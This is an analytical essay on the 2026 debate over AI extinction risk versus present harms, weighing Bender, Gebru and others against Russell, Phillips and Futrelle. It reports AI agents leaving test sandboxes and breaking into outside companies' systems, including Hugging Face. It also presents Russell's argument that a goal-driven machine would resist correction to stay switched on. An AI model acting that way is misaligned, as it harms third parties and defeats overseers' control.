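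Russell's argument is about incomplete goals. Suppose people care about n features of the world but give a machine a goal that mentions only k of them. In a 2014 comment for the website Edge, he pointed out that a system optimising for those k will often push the remaining n − k to extreme values. In one of his examples, a machine reverses ocean acidification with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. A machine can also reach most goals more easily if it stays switched on, so it would have a reason to stop people from correcting it.

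The powerful machines Russell fears need a model of the world good enough to predict what their actions will do. They don't need communicative intent of their own, but they would be safer if they could work out ours. Their inability to do so is much the same failing that Bender and Koller find in language models.

The argument fits some systems better than others. Russell had in mind machines that maximise a fixed objective, and a model that only predicts the next token isn't obviously one of them. Agents are closer, because developers train them to complete tasks, but the only way to tell how single-mindedly they pursue those tasks is to observe their behaviour.

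Gebru's remark about "faulty, unreliable systems" in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) suggests a better objection than lack of understanding, which is that errors add up over a long plan. If a system gets each step right with probability 0.99, and the errors are independent, a plan of 100 steps works about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) and a plan of 1,000 steps almost never works. But if the system notices its mistakes and can try each step up to three times, with the same chance of success on each try, a step fails only once in a million, and the plan of 1,000 steps works 99.9% of the time. Unreliability therefore protects more when mistakes stay hidden for months, as in a scheme to win over a government, than when they show up at once, as in code that fails to run.

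### A proof and several break-ins

Mistakes also show up at once in computer-checked mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. Outside experts Douglas, Gross and colleagues accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), but said that the earlier human work behind it had not received proper credit.

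Bender objects that claims about "capabilities" extrapolate from scores on a limited set of test questions, and have no support without a theory of how the system gets its answers. That is a fair point about test scores, but nobody has to extrapolate from a proof to see that the system produced it. Gebru told The Paper that she gives no credit to claims from people at AI companies until they publish their data and code and other researchers have checked the claims. A proof that outsiders can check meets much of that demand.

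The proof doesn't show that the system understands physics. A proof checker works only on linguistic form, so a system could in principle find such a proof without connecting its symbols to anything outside mathematics. But if a system can do this by handling only form, we can infer very little from that limitation about what it will be unable to do.

Sam Bowman, a computer scientist then at New York University who later joined Anthropic, warned about this kind of mistake in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022). One of his examples is a 2017 experiment in which adding a distracting sentence to a passage fooled reading-comprehension programs. Researchers kept citing it as a fact about language software after newer models had become much harder to fool. Bowman argued that such claims, often a well-meant response to hype, make critics less credible when they warn about present harms such as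 biased hiring software, and leave people less prepared for what later systems might do.

Exaggerating what AI systems can do can also cause harm. Gebru blames talk of a "machine god" for persuading people that they can use these systems where lives are at stake. People can overestimate and underestimate the same system, because one that is too unreliable to identify a ship may still be good enough to break into a computer.

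In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left a sealed environment during an internal cybersecurity test, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Riemer and Peter recount the episode in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026). Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during tests. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

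### The bridge and the flock

Gebru compares such incidents to a bridge collapse, after which people question the engineers, not the bridge. She told The Paper that OpenAI's researchers trained models to exploit weaknesses, tested them, and saw them do what their training had prepared them to do. With proper isolation, the models would never have had that kind of access to the internet. She finds it absurd to call this a super-powerful AI out of control, and wants to know why the testers managed their environment so badly.

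Salvaggio (2026) agrees in *Models Don't Go Rogue*, which Bender and colleagues recommend as an answer to the idea that OpenAI's models "escaped containment". Two weeks earlier, in *The System From Nowhere*, Salvaggio (2026) had attributed such language to a habit of talking about AI as a force that emerged by itself and leaving out the people who deliberately designed it as a product.

Bender and Hanna answered on the podcast on 3 August. A few days after the disclosure, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "We are now, like, in the singularity", a term for the point at which technological progress escapes human control. In their summary of the episode, the hosts promise to tear up claims about "mathy maths combusting into consciousness".

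These replies do not separate the questions of who is responsible, whether the system has a mind, and how much damage it can do. The critics are right about responsibility. OpenAI and Anthropic built the models and ran the tests, and neither should shift the blame to its software. The critics may well be right about minds too, and the break-ins are not evidence against them, because a program can continue a task in the wrong place without having wishes of its own. But the damage is a separate matter, just as a collapsing bridge can kill people even though it has no mind and its engineers may be at fault.

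The comparison with a bridge collapse also leaves out that these models reached places nobody had meant them to go, whereas a bridge does its damage where it stands. Poor isolation can explain how a model reached the internet, but not how it got past the defences of a company that had no part in the test. Gebru's explanation, that the models did what their training had prepared them for, is compatible with Russell's warning about capable machines with badly specified goals.

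Salvaggio has stopped using the parrot metaphor for agents, partly because, as he writes in *On Flocks*, many listeners stop paying attention when they hear the phrase. He still holds that the models do not think, but says their output can work as "operational text", which gets things done whether or not anybody meant it. When Bender asked him what he thought the systems could do that the 2021 paper denied, he replied that they sometimes produce the text, code or image a person asked for, often with hidden drawbacks. He expects groups of linked agents to compound one another's failures and make it harder to tell who is accountable.

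*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026) adds below its title that AIs "still pose risks", and the two claims are consistent. The size of those risks is harder to judge. No agent in these break-ins resisted being switched off or carried out a plan over months, as the agents in *AI 2027* do, so "thin" is still a reasonable word for the evidence about extinction. "Nonexistent" was easier to defend in late 2024, when Bender and Hanna were writing their book. By the time they repeated it in September 2026, agents had acted outside their developers' intended limits and entered other companies' systems, which is one part of the scenarios Bender and Hanna were dismissing.

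## Is talk of extinction a distraction that serves the industry?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and Stuart Russell. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", among other works.

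In a statement on 31 March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected to the letter calling for an AI pause, which had cited their paper. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" drowned these out (quoted in Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). They said the letter ignored harms already under way, with companies exploiting workers and taking data on a huge scale, synthetic media spreading, and a few people gaining too much power. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products put out. Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

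Gebru and her co-authors were right about the letter's emphasis, but it also raised some present concerns, including machine-made propaganda. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) quotes the letter's question about whether to "automate away all the jobs". Gebru and her co-authors agreed with the letter that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions, and added that academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley shouldn't either.

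Talk of extinction could be a distraction even if language models understood every word. Bender, Gebru and Hanna have made four separate claims along these lines. They say that people who promise utopia and people who fear catastrophe share one belief, that warnings of extinction advertise the product and encourage rules that suit the industry, that these warnings draw attention away from present harm, and that the warnings come from a particular family of ideologies.

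### Boosters and doomers

*The AI Con* calls people who expect great benefit from powerful AI "boosters" and people who expect catastrophe "doomers". It describes the two groups as "two sides of the same coin" (p. 138, quoted in Bender and colleagues' reading list). According to the book, both believe that AI is inevitable, that it will be autonomous and powerful, and that it will turn out well if people make the right choices.

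Some people who warn that AI could cause human extinction also run companies that build it. Gebru told Duran that in 2015 she asked Musk why he worried about AI when climate change was the existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. He later signed the pause letter, and he now runs an AI company. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also continued to build AI after signing a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

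The description fits campaigners much less well, because someone who asks governments to ban a technology doesn't think it inevitable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people Bender and Hanna would call doomers, complained that the pause letter did not go far enough and wanted a pause with no end date. Anyone who supports a ban has to agree with Bender and her co-authors on the parrots paper, who wrote in their statement that the race to build larger systems is not a fixed path on which people can choose only the speed.

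Both the AI industry and the people who warn of extinction believe that AI will be powerful. That belief may be wrong, but sharing it isn't suspicious, because the same power can lead some people to want a technology and others to fear it.

### Warnings as advertising

The British writer Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that companies advertise AI by saying it might kill everyone. He describes this as "criti-hype", a word the technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". A machine that could end humanity would have to be extraordinarily capable, so investors who hear the warning also hear what their money might buy. The danger then becomes a reason to build the machine, because careful people must get there before reckless ones do. Gebru told Duran that the message amounts to promising utopia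 if "the good guys" control the machine and an apocalypse if anyone else does.

Gebru also accuses the companies of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the rules meant to restrain it written to suit itself. In October 2026 she told Democracy Now! that their leaders were "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while lobbying to regulate themselves, so that nobody could hold them liable under existing law. Two days earlier, President Trump and executives from Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies had signed a set of voluntary safety standards at the White House (Goodman, 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*). Hanna and Bender had made a similar complaint in August 2023, in an article that the Deccan Herald reprinted. They called an earlier round of White House promises "toothless" and said that talk of existential risk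 was misdirecting regulators.

The voluntary standards are good evidence that AI companies prefer rules they find acceptable. They are weaker evidence that fear of extinction produced those rules, since companies in many industries ask to regulate themselves without claiming that their products could destroy the world. Gebru's account of the financial motive is also hard to test. She told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic were playing up the danger to help them list on the stock market and win defence contracts, and then that they were using it as an excuse not to list. Either claim may be true, but together they would explain both a listing and the lack of one, so they predict little.

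Some of the people who gave these warnings had something to lose by doing so. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "gambling with our lives". *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026) quotes him as adding, "This is not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and stayed there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) reports that two more researchers, one at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind, then said they were leaving for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

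Other warnings involve much less sacrifice. In July 2026, staff of rival AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support tools that would let the world "pace" AI development. The head of a watchdog group told Fortune (2026) that such agreement was striking in such a bitterly competitive industry. But the signatories did not ask any company to slow down, so the statement was easy to sign.

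That September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI. According to Phillips, it would also pause advanced AI research until the United States had a strict safety regime, and direct the government to seek international treaties. A company seeking favorable rules would not ask for a ban on the technology it says it is building. If the companies raised the alarm to get such rules, they have at least partly lost control of how politicians use their warnings. A pause could still help incumbents if newcomers could not afford to comply with the regime that followed, but that would depend on how Congress wrote it.

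### Why motive doesn't settle the matter

Suppose the critics are right about every executive. It is tempting to conclude that the danger is made up, but a small piece of probability shows why this doesn't follow:

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning | danger is real) / P(warning | danger is not real)

If an executive would give the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the two probabilities are equal and their ratio is 1. A listener should then disregard the warning and believe whatever the other evidence supports. The warning would be evidence of safety only if executives were more likely to give it when there was no danger than when there was one.

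Resignations deserve more weight, since people seldom give up a good job for a belief they don't hold. But they show only that the belief is sincere, and a sincere researcher can be mistaken. Seymour is consistent in accepting that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith while thinking they are wrong. Whether they are right depends on what the systems do and how well anyone can control them.

Motive does matter in deciding who should write the rules. Even if the executives' warnings are entirely correct, their financial interest is a good reason to keep them from drafting the laws that would apply to them. Gebru's point about liability holds for that reason, whatever the chance of extinction.

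### Do the warnings crowd out present harm?

Bender told the BBC in May 2026 that AI companies are "saying 'look over here'" while damaging the environment and exploiting workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). This claim is about cause and effect, so researchers can test at least part of it.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 3,000 split evenly between the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. One group read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about present harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing.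 Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines compared with reading nothing. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, some will look significant by luck, so they corrected for this.

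| What participants rated | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | −0.42, just short of significant after correction | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |

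The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them care less about present harms. In all groups, participants rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought present harms were more likely. Only the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment supports the critics' view, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment.

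This is good evidence against one version of the distraction claim, that frightening headlines make ordinary readers stop worrying about bias or lost jobs. It doesn't cover the version that matters most to Bender and Gebru. Participants read a few headlines once and answered immediately, and years of coverage might have a different effect. They could also rate both kinds of risk as serious, but committees have limited hearing time and research funders have limited money. Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

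The evidence on whether talk of extinction distracts institutions is patchy. At a panel in April 2026, Sanders said that the Senate had held no serious discussions of the existential threat. Bender and Hanna (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* that one of Chuck Schumer's nine AI forums had dealt with nothing else. The correction is fair, but the other eight forums were not devoted to extinction. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which followed the year's most prominent warnings about extinction, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's own institute $1.1 million for two years, after giving it $1 million for three years in 2021.

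Events in Britain give the critics some support. Three of the four discussions of risk at its AI Safety Summit in November 2023 concerned dangers related to extinction. Phillips says that the country's AI Security Institute has shifted from ethical concerns to cyberwarfare and catastrophic risks. He rightly cites this as evidence that credible public bodies take the danger seriously, but the shift also moved the institute's attention away from the subjects Bender and Gebru want it to study. Whether that was a mistake depends on how large each danger is, so the distraction argument can't replace an argument about the risks themselves.

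### TESCREAL

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to seven linked ideologies. Their acronym, TESCREAL, stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to take human beings beyond their present limits. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the far future. Some of the others look forward to runaway machine intelligence or to settling space.

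In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that the movements in the TESCREAL "bundle" inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics, along with its discriminatory attitudes. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru says that eugenics was her main interest from the start. The acronym arose because people such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom had ties to several of the movements, and explaining such ties for every name made the paper "unmanageable".

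The history helps explain why some wealthy people worry more about AI than about climate change. In longtermist arithmetic, almost any chance of extinction can outweigh everything else. On the podcast, Bender mocks the figure of 10⁵⁸ possible future people. If one accepts that figure, even a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of losing them all is an expected loss of 10²⁸ lives, far more than any harm happening now. Someone who rejects this way of counting has good reason to distrust priorities that rest on it.

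Hubinger's warning doesn't depend on longtermism. A 10% chance of killing the roughly 8 billion people now alive is an expected loss of 800 million lives, without counting any future people. If the 10% is anywhere near right, even someone who has never heard of longtermism should be alarmed. Anyone who thinks it's a fantasy should dispute the estimate itself, and the history of the seven movements doesn't show whether the estimate is right. Russell's argument about machines with incomplete goals doesn't mention future people either.

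Tracing an idea to eugenics has the same weakness. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression, were committed eugenicists, and researchers who measure bias in AI systems use those methods every day. Gebru and Torres would need to show that a particular claim about AI still depends on eugenicist prejudice. They come closer to showing this for claims about who deserves to shape the future than for claims about what a machine could do.

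The bundle also includes both people who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible and people who want to prohibit it, so belonging to one of the seven movements is a poor guide to which policy someone supports. The paper's best argument does not depend on the bundle. Gebru and Torres say that engineers can test a system made for a defined task, but nobody can properly test the safety of a system that is supposed to do everything. Many of the people they criticise would agree, and would give this as a reason to stop building such systems.

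### The left divides

These arguments intensified in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation and the Sanders–Casar announcement. Much of the quarrel took place in left-wing magazines, among people who all distrusted the companies.

Seymour's essay starts with the sales pitch but soon turns to machine minds. A language model, he writes, has no more internal goals than a thermostat does. He argues that researchers who speak of its "goals" are describing a pattern in its output, and that they go wrong when they treat the pattern as a cause that could produce new goals, such as staying switched on. He is right that the word "goals" can lead to this mistake, but a system with no goals of its own can still do damage, as a collapsing bridge does.

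*Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) makes a more careful argument, which doesn't depend on whether the warnings are sincere. Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had all just called for AI development to slow down. Lennard writes that talk of existential risk is a "highly convenient" way for them to avoid known harms, and notes that the warnings came as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. This may well be true of the executives, but it is harder to apply to people with no product to protect. Lennard also mentions that AI shares had fallen during the latest wave of warnings, which would be an unwelcome result if the warnings were meant as advertising.

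Phillips, whose essay also appeared in *Jacobin*, grants that earlier panics about nanotechnology and the Large Hadron Collider came to nothing. But he points out that the wolf does eventually come in the story of the boy who cried wolf, and false alarms are dangerous because people stop checking. He lists people who gain nothing from AI hype, including Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned about risks to the banking system. Bailey's warning supports Phillips's more modest claim that AI could be far more dangerous than the critics admit, but not that it could kill everyone.

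Futrelle goes further and tells readers of *The Nation* to "be afraid, and regulate aggressively". He bases his case mainly on the summer's break-ins by AI agents. He quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, as saying that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra knew the incident in unusual detail, but her percentage is an impression, since nobody knows how far such an attack is from a full takeover. The left-wing editor Nathan Robinson asked how AI would actually kill every person on Earth, which such figures don't explain.

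Bender, Hanna and the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal had watched and discussed Sanders's panel in a May episode of the podcast. Hanna was frustrated that he mentioned data centres and labour only in passing. Maréchal objected to comparing AI with nuclear weapons, because the weapons exist and nobody talks as if they made the decisions. Bender added that arms treaties bind governments to limit their own actions, whereas an AI treaty would have them promise to regulate private companies. But governments have made that kind of promise before. Under the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, most of them made by private companies.

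Maréchal thought that Sanders, like other progressives, had mistaken effective altruists for allies because they had a shared opponent in the technology industry's right wing and were putting money into congressional primaries. Her warning about coalitions is reasonable, but she also agreed with much of what Sanders said at a press conference she had attended a few weeks earlier, which he held with nurses, teachers, flight attendants and car workers. Apart from a few phrases in his opening remarks, she thought he was "really on point" about what AI could do to labour.
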